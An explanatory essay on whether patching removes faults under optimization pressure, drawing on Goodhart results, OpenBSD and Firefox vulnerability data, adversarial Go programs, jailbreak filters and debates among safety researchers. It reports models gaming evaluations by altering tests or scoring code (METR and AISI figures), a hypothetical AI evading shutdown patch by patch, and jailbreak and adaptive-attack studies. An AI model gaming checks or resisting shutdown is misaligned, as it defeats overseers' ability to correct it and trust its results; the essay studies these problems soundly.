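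In their simulation, the system chose the strategy with the highest apparent return from 10,000, of which 10% were unethical. The apparent returns followed a bell curve. If the unethical strategies had no advantage, the system picked one about 10% of the time, as a random choice would. If their apparent returns were half a standard deviation higher on average, it picked one 41% of the time. If their returns were instead 20% more spread out, the figure was 54%, and with both advantages it was 87%. Beale and colleagues proved that, when returns follow a bell curve, any such advantage pushes the chance of picking an unethical strategy towards 100% as the number of strategies grows.

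The same kind of model works for the purchasing program. One offer in 10,000 is faulty, and the program picks the best of 10,000 offers. The advantages below are measured in standard deviations of the scores.

| Average advantage of faulty options | Chance of picking a faulty one |
|---|---|
| They always score highest | 63% |
| 4 standard deviations | about 42% |
| 2 standard deviations | about 4% |
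| Half a standard deviation | about 0.06% |
| None | 0.01% |
| Half a standard deviation worse | about 0.001% |

So a slight advantage makes the failure rate six times worse, rather than 6,300 times. More searching would raise the rate, but very slowly. With an advantage of half a standard deviation, the program would have to compare roughly 10⁷⁷ offers to have an even chance of picking a faulty one. The limit that Beale and colleagues proved is correct, but no real search would get near it when faults are this rare and the advantage is this small. If the faulty scores were 20% more spread out instead, about 10¹⁴ offers would be enough, which a large computer search might manage.

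In the last row of the table, searching makes the program safer. If the program read prices as higher than they are, rather than lower, it would almost never buy because of a misreading, even though the number of faults and the test results would be the same.

A searcher can also allow for errors in its estimates. The option with the highest estimated value tends to be overestimated, an effect called the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains the standard remedy, which is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge and lower high estimates accordingly. For example, a purchasing program that accounts for what suppliers normally charge would treat an offer at a hundredth of the usual price as a probable misreading. This works well when the designers know roughly how wrong the estimates can be.

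### Why two results on extreme scores seem to conflict

Beale and colleagues found an exception for fat-tailed returns, where very high values are much more common than on a bell curve. With these returns, the chance of picking an unethical strategy levels off below 100%. For the Pareto distribution, a standard fat-tailed distribution, a search multiplies the odds of picking one by at most (1 + γ)^ν, where γ is the extra spread of the unethical returns and ν is larger when the tail is thinner. With 20% extra spread and ν = 3, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.2³, or about 1.7. The same extra spread multiplied them by more than ten in the bell-curve simulation, so fat tails appear to make a search safer.

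Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) seem to have found the reverse in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They studied language models trained to score well with a reward model, a program that has learned to predict people's ratings. The reward model's score is the true value of an answer plus some error. Developers usually penalise the language model for straying too far from its original behaviour, hoping to keep the error under control.

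Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed (fat-tailed), a model can get an enormous average reward while staying close to the original model and being no more useful. It can do this by giving answers with extreme errors very rarely, which hardly changes its overall behaviour. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, the true value of the answers keeps rising as the penalty for departing from the original model is relaxed.

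The two results concern the tails of different things. In Beale and colleagues' main model, good and bad options have tails of the same shape, and the bad ones have a modest advantage. On a bell curve, the best scores are close together. The highest of 10,000 is on average only about a quarter of a standard deviation above the second highest, so a small advantage often determines which option scores highest. With the Pareto distribution and ν = 3, the highest is on average 50% above the second highest, however many options there are, so an advantage of 20% matters much less than chance.

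Kwa and colleagues argue that it matters whether an extreme score comes from true value or from error. Suppose genuine discounts at the factory rarely exceed 30%, while a misplaced decimal point can make an offer look 99% cheaper. Nearly all of the most extreme bargains will then be misreadings. Beale and colleagues likewise conclude in their appendix that if bad options have a heavier tail than good ones, a large enough search is practically certain to pick a bad one. Heavy tails are therefore reassuring only when good options have them too.

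*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) supports the same conclusion. When a measure's error has a heavier tail than the true goal, selecting more strictly by that measure can eventually make the results worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimated that, with heavy-tailed errors, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal may be good enough only to narrow the options to about the top half. Safely narrowing them to the top 1% would take a correlation of about 0.99995. When errors follow a bell curve, the correlation among the top options falls very slowly, so people can be far more selective.

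It isn't clear which case applies to AI training. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), and their scores looked mostly light-tailed. An automatic search for text that the larger model would overrate also found no extreme rewards. This is mildly reassuring, but both models were small. The safe result also requires errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubted that this holds in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed how much this matters by constructing a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, even though the errors have the same average and spread for every option. In that case, a strong enough search makes the outcome arbitrarily bad.

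### What a search can find

Picking the best of many random options does not help find a fault as rare as those in Yudkowsky's one-kilobyte program, where one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is bad. To find such a fault, the searcher needs clues that make some inputs better guesses than others. The password attack worked because the attacker could tell from the delays when the first character was right.

Such clues can lead a search to a very rare fault. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the routine for squaring large numbers once gave a wrong answer for only about one input in 2¹²⁸, or 3 × 10³⁸. Random tests had almost no chance of finding this fault, but a fuzzer, a program that feeds altered inputs to another program, found it when someone tried one after the fault was known. The fuzzer kept any input that reached a new part of the code and altered it further. Each new part was a clue, so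 the fuzzer could approach the fault in small steps.

A 128-bit encryption key is just as rare among the possible keys, and an attacker knows exactly what the right one would do. But with a sound cipher, nothing shows the attacker that a guess is nearly correct, and trying every key at a billion billion guesses a second would take about ten trillion years. The two targets are equally rare, so developers can't judge from rarity alone whether a search will find a fault. They also need to know whether anything guides the search towards it. Training usually has such guidance, because the procedure works out which small changes to the model's internal values would improve the score. It can move step by step towards a fault that raises the score a little even when partly formed, but it has no guidance towards one that raises the score only when every detail is right.

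The number of options can also be misleading. If the factory's 10,000 offers were 100 offers, each copied 100 times, and the program misread every copy in the same way, the chance of a wrong purchase would be 1% instead of 63%. Beale and colleagues likewise recommended estimating how many effectively independent options a search has.

No search can find a fault that doesn't exist. Garrabrant opened his post with a puzzle about the number 82,000, which uses only the digits 0 and 1 when written in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. No number above 1 with up to 2,000 digits does so in all of bases 2 through 6, and a rough probability argument suggests that no larger number does either, though nobody has proved it. A reader objected that this example undermines Garrabrant's case, because if no such number exists, even a superintelligence can't produce one.

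A fault does no harm if the search has no way to act on it. If the purchasing program could order only at prices a clerk had already checked, comparing more offers would not lead it to buy at a misread price, even if it still misread one offer in 10,000.

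## Does patching a fault remove it or move it?

Suppose an AI system scores every available action and takes the one with the highest score. A harmful action scores 10, a close variant of it scores 9.9, and the action the designers intended scores 9. If the designers notice the harmful action and ban it, the system will take the variant, which still outscores the intended action by 0.9 and may be just as harmful as the banned one.

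Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how, when developers block the option a search ranks highest, the search tends to settle on the most similar option that the block doesn't cover.

If there are only a few variants, the developers can ban them all. With nine variants scoring 9.9, 9.8 and so on down to 9.1, ten bans would leave the intended action on top. They can also use a penalty that spreads from the action they saw to others like it:

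| Action | Original score | After a ban on the harmful action | After a penalty of 2, half of which carries over to the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 10 | banned | 8 |
| Close variant | 9.9 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Intended action | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In the last column the system does what its developers wanted, although they never saw the variant. But the margin is small. If a tenth of the penalty also fell on the intended action, its score would drop to 8.8 and the variant would again score higher. The penalty has to fall more heavily on the variants than on the behaviour the developers want to keep.

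### Why the same problem can come back

Arbital's main example is an imaginary AI system that aims to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with chores. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug they haven't penalised. They penalise forcing any drug on anyone, and it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, it goes back to doing chores and all seems well. Once it is too capable for anyone to edit, it thinks of altering people's brains directly.

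Each penalty in the story works until the system learns to consider more options. Arbital therefore treats good behaviour after a patch as weak evidence that a more capable version will behave well.

The pattern depends on conditions that many systems don't meet. Something has to be searching for whatever serves the goal, and the options have to be too varied for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who bans the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent to it. The designers must also be unable to state exactly what they want. A chess program doesn't need repeated patches to its definition of winning, because the rules define checkmate.

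People sometimes do the same. After a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often move to the nearest practice that its wording still allows. LeCun gave laws as an example of how society corrects bad objectives. Laws often do work, but they also leave loopholes.

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, an early AI program, found loopholes of this kind in a naval wargame. It designed a fleet in which damaged warships swapped places with ships held in reserve, which the rules allowed but players rarely did. The tournament's directors changed the rules for 1982 to make the swap slower. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they removed. For example, a damaged ship could sink itself to avoid making the fleet less agile.

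A commenter on Arbital's page objected that nobody sensible would build an advanced system to maximise a simple goal minus a list of exceptions, because the design is plainly hopeless. On this view, the happiness story is an argument against one design, not against patching in general. Another commenter thought the disagreement depended on whether advanced systems will search a wide range of options for the one that scores highest on some measure. If they do, replacing an explicit list with a learned measure makes loopholes less obvious, but the system can still search for them.

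Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a problem patch-resistant if it reappears in another form after a simple fix. Such a problem may still be solvable, but one should distrust easy solutions to it.

Some faults resist patching because they come from a strategy that helps with almost any goal. Avoiding being switched off, as in Russell's coffee example, is one such strategy. Suppose programmers give an AI system a shutdown function and the system deletes it. They add a penalty for deleting or blocking the function, so the system arranges to restart after shutting down. They penalise running after a shutdown, so it builds another program to carry on its work while it is off. None of these patches removes the system's reason for avoiding shutdown.

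The other source is that what people want can be complicated, while the patches are simple. A system told to increase smiling might force people's faces into smiles. If its designers redefine the goal as pleasure, it might propose drugs. In familiar cases, each new definition is closer to what the designers meant, but the highest-scoring outcome may still be a strange one.

Arbital compares this to an old problem in AI research. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar unless one also hears of an earthquake, which can set off the alarm too. Researchers who tried to write such reasoning as logical rules needed more and more special cases. Bayesian networks, which represent causes and their probabilities, handle it compactly. Since a problem that resisted patching under one method was fairly easy with another, a long run of failed patches may mean that the developers are using the wrong method.

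### Can a system learn the rule behind the patches?

Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI safety, suggested that an AI could learn a general rule from a series of failed patches. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners tell it not to break white vases and it breaks a blue one, so they add blue vases to the list, then red ones. From what these bans have in common, the robot could infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. This corresponds to the penalty that carries over to the variant in the scoring example.

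Even the ban on white vases requires some generalization, since the robot has to recognise one in any room and any light. Armstrong hoped that a system given enough varied patches would generalize much further, and might work out, without being told, that it shouldn't imprison children. One reader thought that developers would write general patches anyway. A child who is shouted at for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break blue ones.

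The same patches can fit several rules. The robot's list includes only broken vases that somebody noticed, so "don't break vases" and "don't break vases where people will notice" fit it equally well. Another reader pointed out that the simplest rule may be the wrong one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may explain its rewards more simply than the goal they intended. Armstrong himself asked whether a system could learn from patches without learning to manipulate the people who write them.

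Neither the penalty stories nor the vases are experiments. They show how a fix could fail or succeed, but not how often either happens.

### Old code and new code in OpenBSD

Ordinary software is a good test of whether patching depletes the supply of faults, because a corrected line of code usually stays corrected and public records go back decades. In an early study, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, took this to mean that the supply is practically inexhaustible. By its rule of thumb of one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of commercial code, a product of 30 million lines would have about 10,000 of them. If finding bugs barely reduces their number, nobody can do much to make a version more secure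 after it ships.

But failing to rule out a constant rate doesn't show that the rate is constant. Rescorla also had to rely on a database that didn't reliably record when each vulnerability had entered the code. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tried to improve on this by studying OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security. They traced 140 vulnerabilities, reported over seven and a half years, back through the source code to the version that introduced each one.

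Of these, 87 had been there since the start of the study. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop too large to be explained by chance. A reliability growth model gave an estimated rate of one report every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. It also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

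The decline was slow. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old vulnerabilities, even though OpenBSD's developers had audited the code before the study began. Ozment had suggested faster progress in an earlier analysis, but later told readers, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, to use the newer, slower estimate.

New code partly offset the gains. One can work this out from the authors' table of when each vulnerability entered the code and when someone fixed it:

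| Period | Old vulnerabilities fixed | Vulnerabilities fixed in later code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seven versions (about 3.5 years) | 55 | 18 | 73 |
| Last eight versions (about 4 years) | 32 | 35 | 67 |

The middle column was bound to rise, because there was no later code on the first day. Even so, the total fell much less than the number of old vulnerabilities did. Patching was removing faults from the original code while the developers kept adding new ones. Unchanged original code still made up 61% of the final version.

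Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking. If half as many researchers had examined OpenBSD in the later years, reports might have fallen even if the number of remaining vulnerabilities had not. This suspicion is reasonable because effort and fixes can rise and fall together. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012), a study of Mozilla and two other projects, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's code changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Ozment and Schechter also treated some bundles of related fixes as one vulnerability, which could make the decline look steeper. But they did not count changes that made the remaining vulnerabilities less harmful as improvements.

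A longer study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports them. Shi, Zou and colleagues examined 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD over 22 years and 1,630 in the Firefox browser over nine. They concluded that both had become more secure, although today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. They also estimated that the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities was falling in both.

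### Is Firefox running out of vulnerabilities?

Firefox's record changed sharply in 2026, when its maker, Mozilla, began using recent AI models to look for vulnerabilities. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped find 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in one release. It also found 90 other bugs. Mozilla then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 more vulnerabilities in Firefox 150.

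According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the company fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Of the 271 that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. Few could have taken over the browser alone, because of Firefox's sandbox. Some of the bugs fixed that spring were 15 or 20 years old.

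Firefox had been through decades of review and heavy fuzzing by then, so its falling count of vulnerabilities had partly reflected the limits of the people and tools searching for them. Reliability growth models have the same weakness. They estimate how many vulnerabilities remain by extrapolating from past searches, so their estimates are a poor guide to what a much better searcher will find.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Mozilla reasons that attackers, who need only one bug, have benefited from bugs that people could find but automated tools could not. If machines can find all these bugs cheaply, that advantage shrinks. Anderson's example of Paddy and Brian also favours the defender once both sides work fast enough.

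Mozilla had some evidence for this. Its engineers found no kind of vulnerability that people could discover but Mythos Preview could not, and an elite human researcher could have found every bug the model did. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, told Wired that, as far as Mozilla can tell, automated tools now cover the full space of such bugs. Jacobs repeats the remark in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*. But the comparison can include only known bugs, so it would leave out any that neither people nor the model can find yet.

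Researchers kept finding vulnerabilities in Firefox over the following months. In May Mozilla acknowledged that it had not found all of the browser's latent bugs. In late October it released Firefox 159, which fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high-severity. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026) credits OpenAI with reporting 41 and Mozilla's own staff with 102. In November OpenAI said that a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some of these may be among the 41 OpenAI vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159.

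These numbers don't form a trend, because the models had different amounts of time and help, and Firefox kept changing while they searched. Mozilla also used to group many memory bugs it found internally under one public identifier, and now publishes each separately. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that counts of identifiers don't reliably measure security, partly because companies don't have to assign one to a bug they find themselves.

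A better test would have two searchers examine the same frozen version separately and count how many bugs both find. If one finds 100 bugs, the other finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, the second searcher has found 40% of the first one's bugs. If that is also its share of all the bugs, there are about 200 in total, and neither searcher has found about 60 of them. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. The estimate is usually too low when both searchers are good at finding the same kinds of bug. But a large overlap between very different methods would be much stronger evidence for Mozilla's claim than a long list of fixes.

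The claim that the defects are finite is very plausible for an unchanging version of Firefox. In 2026, a better search helped remove hundreds of them in a month, but that does not show that the search is nearly complete. Mozilla itself noted that AI-assisted development could make code harder to understand and bugs more complex, perhaps faster than bug-finding tools improve.

A finished fix also has to reach users. Once Mozilla publishes a change, an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong while many people still run the old version. In *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, Thomas describes an experiment in which researchers at Epoch AI asked the model GLM 5.3 to build attacks from information available when each version came out. The attacks compromised six versions of Firefox. Mozilla now plans to stagger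 some fixes so that an attacker gets fewer clues about the different layers of defence at once.

Some fixes never arrive. *Patching is Not Security* (2014), from CERIAS, a security research institute at Purdue University, describes a worm spreading through Linksys home routers. The company had promised a fix within weeks, but three months later it still hadn't published one. CERIAS argued that needing a patch is already a failure. Almost all software would fail that standard, but the routers show that being able to patch a product does little good if its maker doesn't release the patch.

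### Go programs that kept losing

Developers usually fix a fault in a trained network by training it further, because there is no single line of code to correct. They cannot tell by inspecting the network which cases the change covers, so they have to search for faults again to find out.

Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The board game Go is a favourable test case because its rules are exact, the winner is always clear and the best programs play far better than any person. Even so, earlier researchers had trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat the open-source program KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games at settings where KataGo was superhuman. Even amateurs could beat the adversary.

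Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already added positions from the known attack to its training. The researchers trained another version over nine rounds, and in each round it trained against an adversary before a new adversary trained against it. They also built a Go program on a different type of network, the vision transformer, in case the old type caused the weakness. For each defended program they trained a new adversary, which could practise against it as often as it needed.

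| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against adversaries | 81% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

Some of the defences protected against known attacks, but the new adversaries still won, and most of their reliable attacks were variants of the same general kind. The programs had learned to handle examples of the weakness without learning anything general enough to cover the rest. Armstrong hoped a system could avoid this failure.

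This is probably the clearest demonstration of patch resistance in a real AI system, because the researchers searched for a new attack after each fix instead of replaying the old one. However, the test was hard on the defender, because the program stayed the same while the adversary practised, whereas a company can watch for an attack and respond. The test also ran for only nine rounds, so it can't show what hundreds more would achieve.

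Researchers who defend image classifiers had learned a similar lesson earlier. A change that people hardly notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven mainly made it harder for standard attacks to find changes that would fool the classifier. Adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. Training on altered pictures did better. On one standard set of small photographs, a classifier trained this way still labelled about 47% of attacked pictures correctly.

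Researchers who built later defences knew about adaptive attacks and often tried some themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry (2020) still got past all 13 defences they chose. A developer who has just built a defence may be the wrong person to look for a way around it. Schell's new tiger teams similarly found holes that earlier teams had missed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences for language models, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the originally reported rates were mostly near zero.

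### Blocking a family of jailbreaks

Developers of language models can watch for new jailbreaks and block each one quickly without waiting for a perfect defence, provided the block also covers similar jailbreaks. Peng, Michael, Sleight and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Rapid Response*. They had a language model produce many jailbreaks similar to an example they had seen, then used these to train a filter that checks incoming requests.

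Given a single example of each strategy, the best filter cut the success rate of further jailbreaks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified kinds not among the examples by a factor of more than 15. The protection carried over to new attacks, as it had failed to do in Go, but it was weaker against jailbreaks that differed more from the examples.

Suppose that half of all attempts succeeded before the patch. A 240-fold reduction would leave about one success in 480 familiar attempts, and a 15-fold reduction about one in 30 modified ones. If attempts are independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding after about 330 familiar attempts, but after only about 20 modified ones. Someone could make 20 attempts in an afternoon, unless the developer noticed the failures and closed the account.

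The filter was also tested against easier attacks than the Go programs were. The jailbreaks followed strategies that the researchers had chosen in advance, and nobody trained a new attacker against the finished filter. *Rapid Response* therefore shows that a patch can generalize well beyond the case that prompted it, while *The Attacker Moves Second* shows how poorly many defences do against people who study them. The two results are compatible, because most people who use a jailbreak copy an existing one.

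A filter can always catch more variants of a jailbreak by blocking more requests, and a filter that blocks everything stops every jailbreak. Its success rate against jailbreaks therefore means little without the share of harmless requests it blocks, which Peng and colleagues also measured. Similarly, the intended action lost to the variant because some of the penalty fell on it.

### How long it takes to break a safeguard

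Even a defence that eventually fails may slow an attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed about 10 minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the later model's.

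That is roughly a 40-fold increase, and among the best evidence that repeated testing and patching can improve AI safeguards. But the comparison covers only two models in one area of misuse, and safeguards varied greatly between developers and kinds of request. The institute had also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

The protection seven hours gives depends on the attacker. At $100 an hour for an expert's time, the cost of breaking the safeguards would rise from about $17 to about $700. That would deter most merely curious people, but not a well-funded group. The cost per attacker also falls if attackers share what they find. If 700 people use the same jailbreak before the developer blocks it, the cost is a dollar each. So the speed of the next patch matters as well as the difficulty of the attack, because a jailbreak that works for only a day is worth less to anyone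 who copies it.

### What separates the patches that held

Patches made a lasting improvement to OpenBSD's original code because it had a limited number of faults, most of it stayed the same, and fixing one fault seldom created another. Firefox may have the same advantage on a larger scale, although its developers have to find bugs faster than they add them. It is much less clear that a language model has a fixed set of faults. Its makers retrain it and replace it with a new model every few months, and it is hard to say what counts as a separate fault when thousands of differently worded requests can produce the same failure.

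When nobody can list the faults, a patch has to cover cases that its developers haven't seen. The filter in *Rapid Response* did this fairly well, but the hardened Go programs did it badly. Testing the failure that prompted the patch can't distinguish the two kinds of fix, because both pass. Developers have to leave some variants of the failure out of the patch and test them afterwards or, better, let someone who fully understands the defence search for new ones.

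A patch that neither empties the pool nor covers every variant can still help by making the remaining faults harder to use. In the scoring example, suppose the variant is worth 9.9 but the effort of finding it subtracts 1. The intended action then wins, 9 to 8.9. This works against a searcher that must spend effort searching and has something nearly as good to do instead, such as a curious user who can give up and ask for something harmless. It works much less well against an attacker who gets nothing from a harmless answer, because the effort then has to outweigh the whole value of the attack.

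## Can a system be pushed into its faults when nobody attacks it?

The factory's purchasing program ended up choosing misread prices even though nobody attacked it. AI safety researchers disagree about whether training and AI agents resemble that program, and whether the lessons of computer security apply to them.

An adversary searches for failures, while an optimizing process searches for a high score on some measure and reaches a failure only if the failure scores well. Suppose a dishonest supplier notices that a purchasing program misreads prices written with a comma, and starts writing all his prices that way. If the developers fix this, he will look for another format that the program misreads. The program will keep choosing the cheapest offer, and will buy at a misread price again only if another misreading turns up among the offers it receives.

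The difference shrinks as the optimizing process gets more options. If the program could also email suppliers, and learned which emails led to the lowest price readings, it might end up asking them all to use commas. It would then be causing the misreadings itself, although its goal would still be a low price.

### Pope's objection to the comparison

In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued against the comparison with computer security in a long reply to an interview with Yudkowsky. He thought most fields were unlike computer security, which would explain why most people find the security mindset counterintuitive. He found machine learning especially strange and thought people shouldn't approach it with intuitions from other fields. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol will usually break it or make it insecure, but neural networks often still work after that kind of rearrangement.

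Tolerating arbitrary changes is different from withstanding a search, though, as KataGo's losses to its adversaries show.

Pope's better argument was that a training method faces no adversary. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But if a training method gave an AI system acceptable values 99% of the time, nothing would be working to lower that figure. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, doesn't change its tendencies in order to defeat the method. Pope considered such a method very close to a full solution, and he expected that developers could improve on it, for example by training several models and having them check one another.

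Two models that each go wrong 1% of the time would both go wrong only once in 10,000 times if their failures were independent. But if they go wrong for the same reason, such as a mistake in the data both learned from, having two of them hardly helps.

Pope accepted that jailbreaks are adversarial, but pointed out that the pressure comes from users, not the model. ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards the odd inputs that would make it break its own rules. He also compared AI systems with people. Torture or starvation could make any decent person behave badly, but nobody concludes that there are no decent people. Pope cared about whether a system heads towards or away from situations that would make it misbehave.

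### Is anything "thinking back"?

One reader replied that software engineering and computer security differ mainly in whether the system is "thinking back". Pope answered that the laws that govern training don't think back, so they are not adversaries. He granted that a misaligned AI would think back once somebody created one, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate.

The reader agreed that training is neutral, but described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well on a given objective and set of data. On this view, the danger is that the program it finds will reason against its developers, not that the search itself will. The reader believed that most objectives would miss the narrow target of an aligned AI, so developers need the security mindset when they choose the objective and the data, before a misaligned system exists.

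Pope was more optimistic about that choice. He thought researchers had already made enormous progress in stopping models from gaming their instructions, mostly by first training them on large amounts of text, from which they learn to generalize sensibly. The two therefore agreed about what training is but disagreed about how often it produces a misaligned system, which neither had measured.

### Shah and Bensinger on avoiding an adversary

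Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discussed a similar question in 2019 in the comments on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. In that post, Pace argued that AI is unusual among engineering fields because its products may themselves become powerful optimizers. He compared a slightly flawed AI system to a bridge that looks for its own weak points and hides them until it can bring itself down.

Shah answered that developers should try never to create a powerful adversarial optimizer, so that they would not need security against one. For example, they might solve the problem for systems slightly more capable than people, then use those systems to help design the next ones. But a chance failure could still turn into adversarial optimization and become hard to correct. Shah concluded that developers need a very low failure rate, although they can pursue it without an adversary working against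 them.

The failure rate would have to be very low. If each new system had a 1% chance of becoming an adversary that nobody could correct, the chance that at least one of 100 systems would do so would be about 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a failure rate of about one in 2,000 per system. By the rule of three, developers would need nearly 6,000 complete training runs without a failure to show this, and nobody trains that many advanced models. So test-and-patch could not show that Shah's condition holds, even with no adversary, and developers would also need to understand why their method works.

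Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Yudkowsky, too, thought it silly to build a powerful adversarial optimizer in any circumstances. They differed over how easy it is to avoid building one. As Bensinger described it, MIRI believed that avoiding one is most of the difficulty, and that the security mindset is more a way to prevent such a system than a safeguard in case one appears. The problem starts when a wide search finds strange and extreme solutions, and an adversary is one likely result. MIRI had made the same point in an earlier dialogue, which treated the adversary as a result of optimization.

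Shah said he had never thought MIRI was planning for an adversary. He agreed that a method that stayed safe even if a system turned out far more powerful than expected would be better, other things being equal. But he thought it would probably take much more time and effort than a method without that guarantee, and he wasn't sure developers could spare either. He also said his optimism depended on AI improving gradually, and that he would be much less hopeful if he expected a sudden jump.

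All of them, Pope included, wanted to avoid creating hostile AI. They disagreed about how often ordinary development would create it by accident, and whether people would get useful warnings beforehand. Shah made two predictions about this that we can now compare with events. He expected powerful AI systems to have learned common-sense rules, so they would not look as if they were ruthlessly pursuing some simple goal. He also hoped that AI systems would first fail in unforeseen but non-catastrophic ways, so that people could learn what to look for.

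### Evolved programs and a boat race

Optimizing processes were exploiting faults long before this argument was made. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected many examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Researchers had evolved programs by altering them at random, keeping the ones that scored best and repeating the process. In one experiment, the programs had to brake a simulated aircraft gently. Some applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score. In another, a program playing a form of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board made moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

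Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward, has also pushed a system into a fault without an attacker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known agent that learned to play a boat-racing game about a decade ago. The game gave points for hitting targets, so the agent kept collecting the same ones and never finished the course.

Random alteration followed by selection involves no planning or malice, so these cases show that a search can reach faults without an adversary. They don't show how often this happens, because researchers are more likely to report a program that exploited a fault than one that braked the aircraft properly. The programs also had no model of what their makers wanted, so it remains open whether a system that had one would behave better.

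### Language models that know they are cheating

METR, an organisation that tests what advanced AI models can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers exploited bugs in the scoring of programming and AI research tasks. When the testers asked, the models disavowed such strategies and showed that they understood users would not want them, but this understanding had not stopped them from exploiting the bugs.

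METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand, partly to make the tasks harder to cheat on. The newest models still tried to cheat, and often succeeded. Some altered the tests or the scoring code, and others found the answer the scorer used to check their work.

Telling a model not to cheat did not reliably help either. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces a METR comparison in which reward hacking occurred 80% of the time with the original prompt and 95% of the time when the prompt asked for only methods the task's designer had probably intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the request didn't solve the problem. A separate check, *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, also found that OpenAI's o3 often cheated after being told not to. It cheated far more than the other models tested, including several versions of Claude. Changes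 to the prompt affected the results considerably.

More recent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It counts any action outside a task's scope, or any action that the rules explicitly ban, if the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates in its cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs for each model:

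| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |

With 475 independent runs, chance can easily move each figure by about three percentage points, so the three GPT models may not differ. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to explain by chance. The rates also come from difficult hacking tests, and most people never ask a model to do anything like them.

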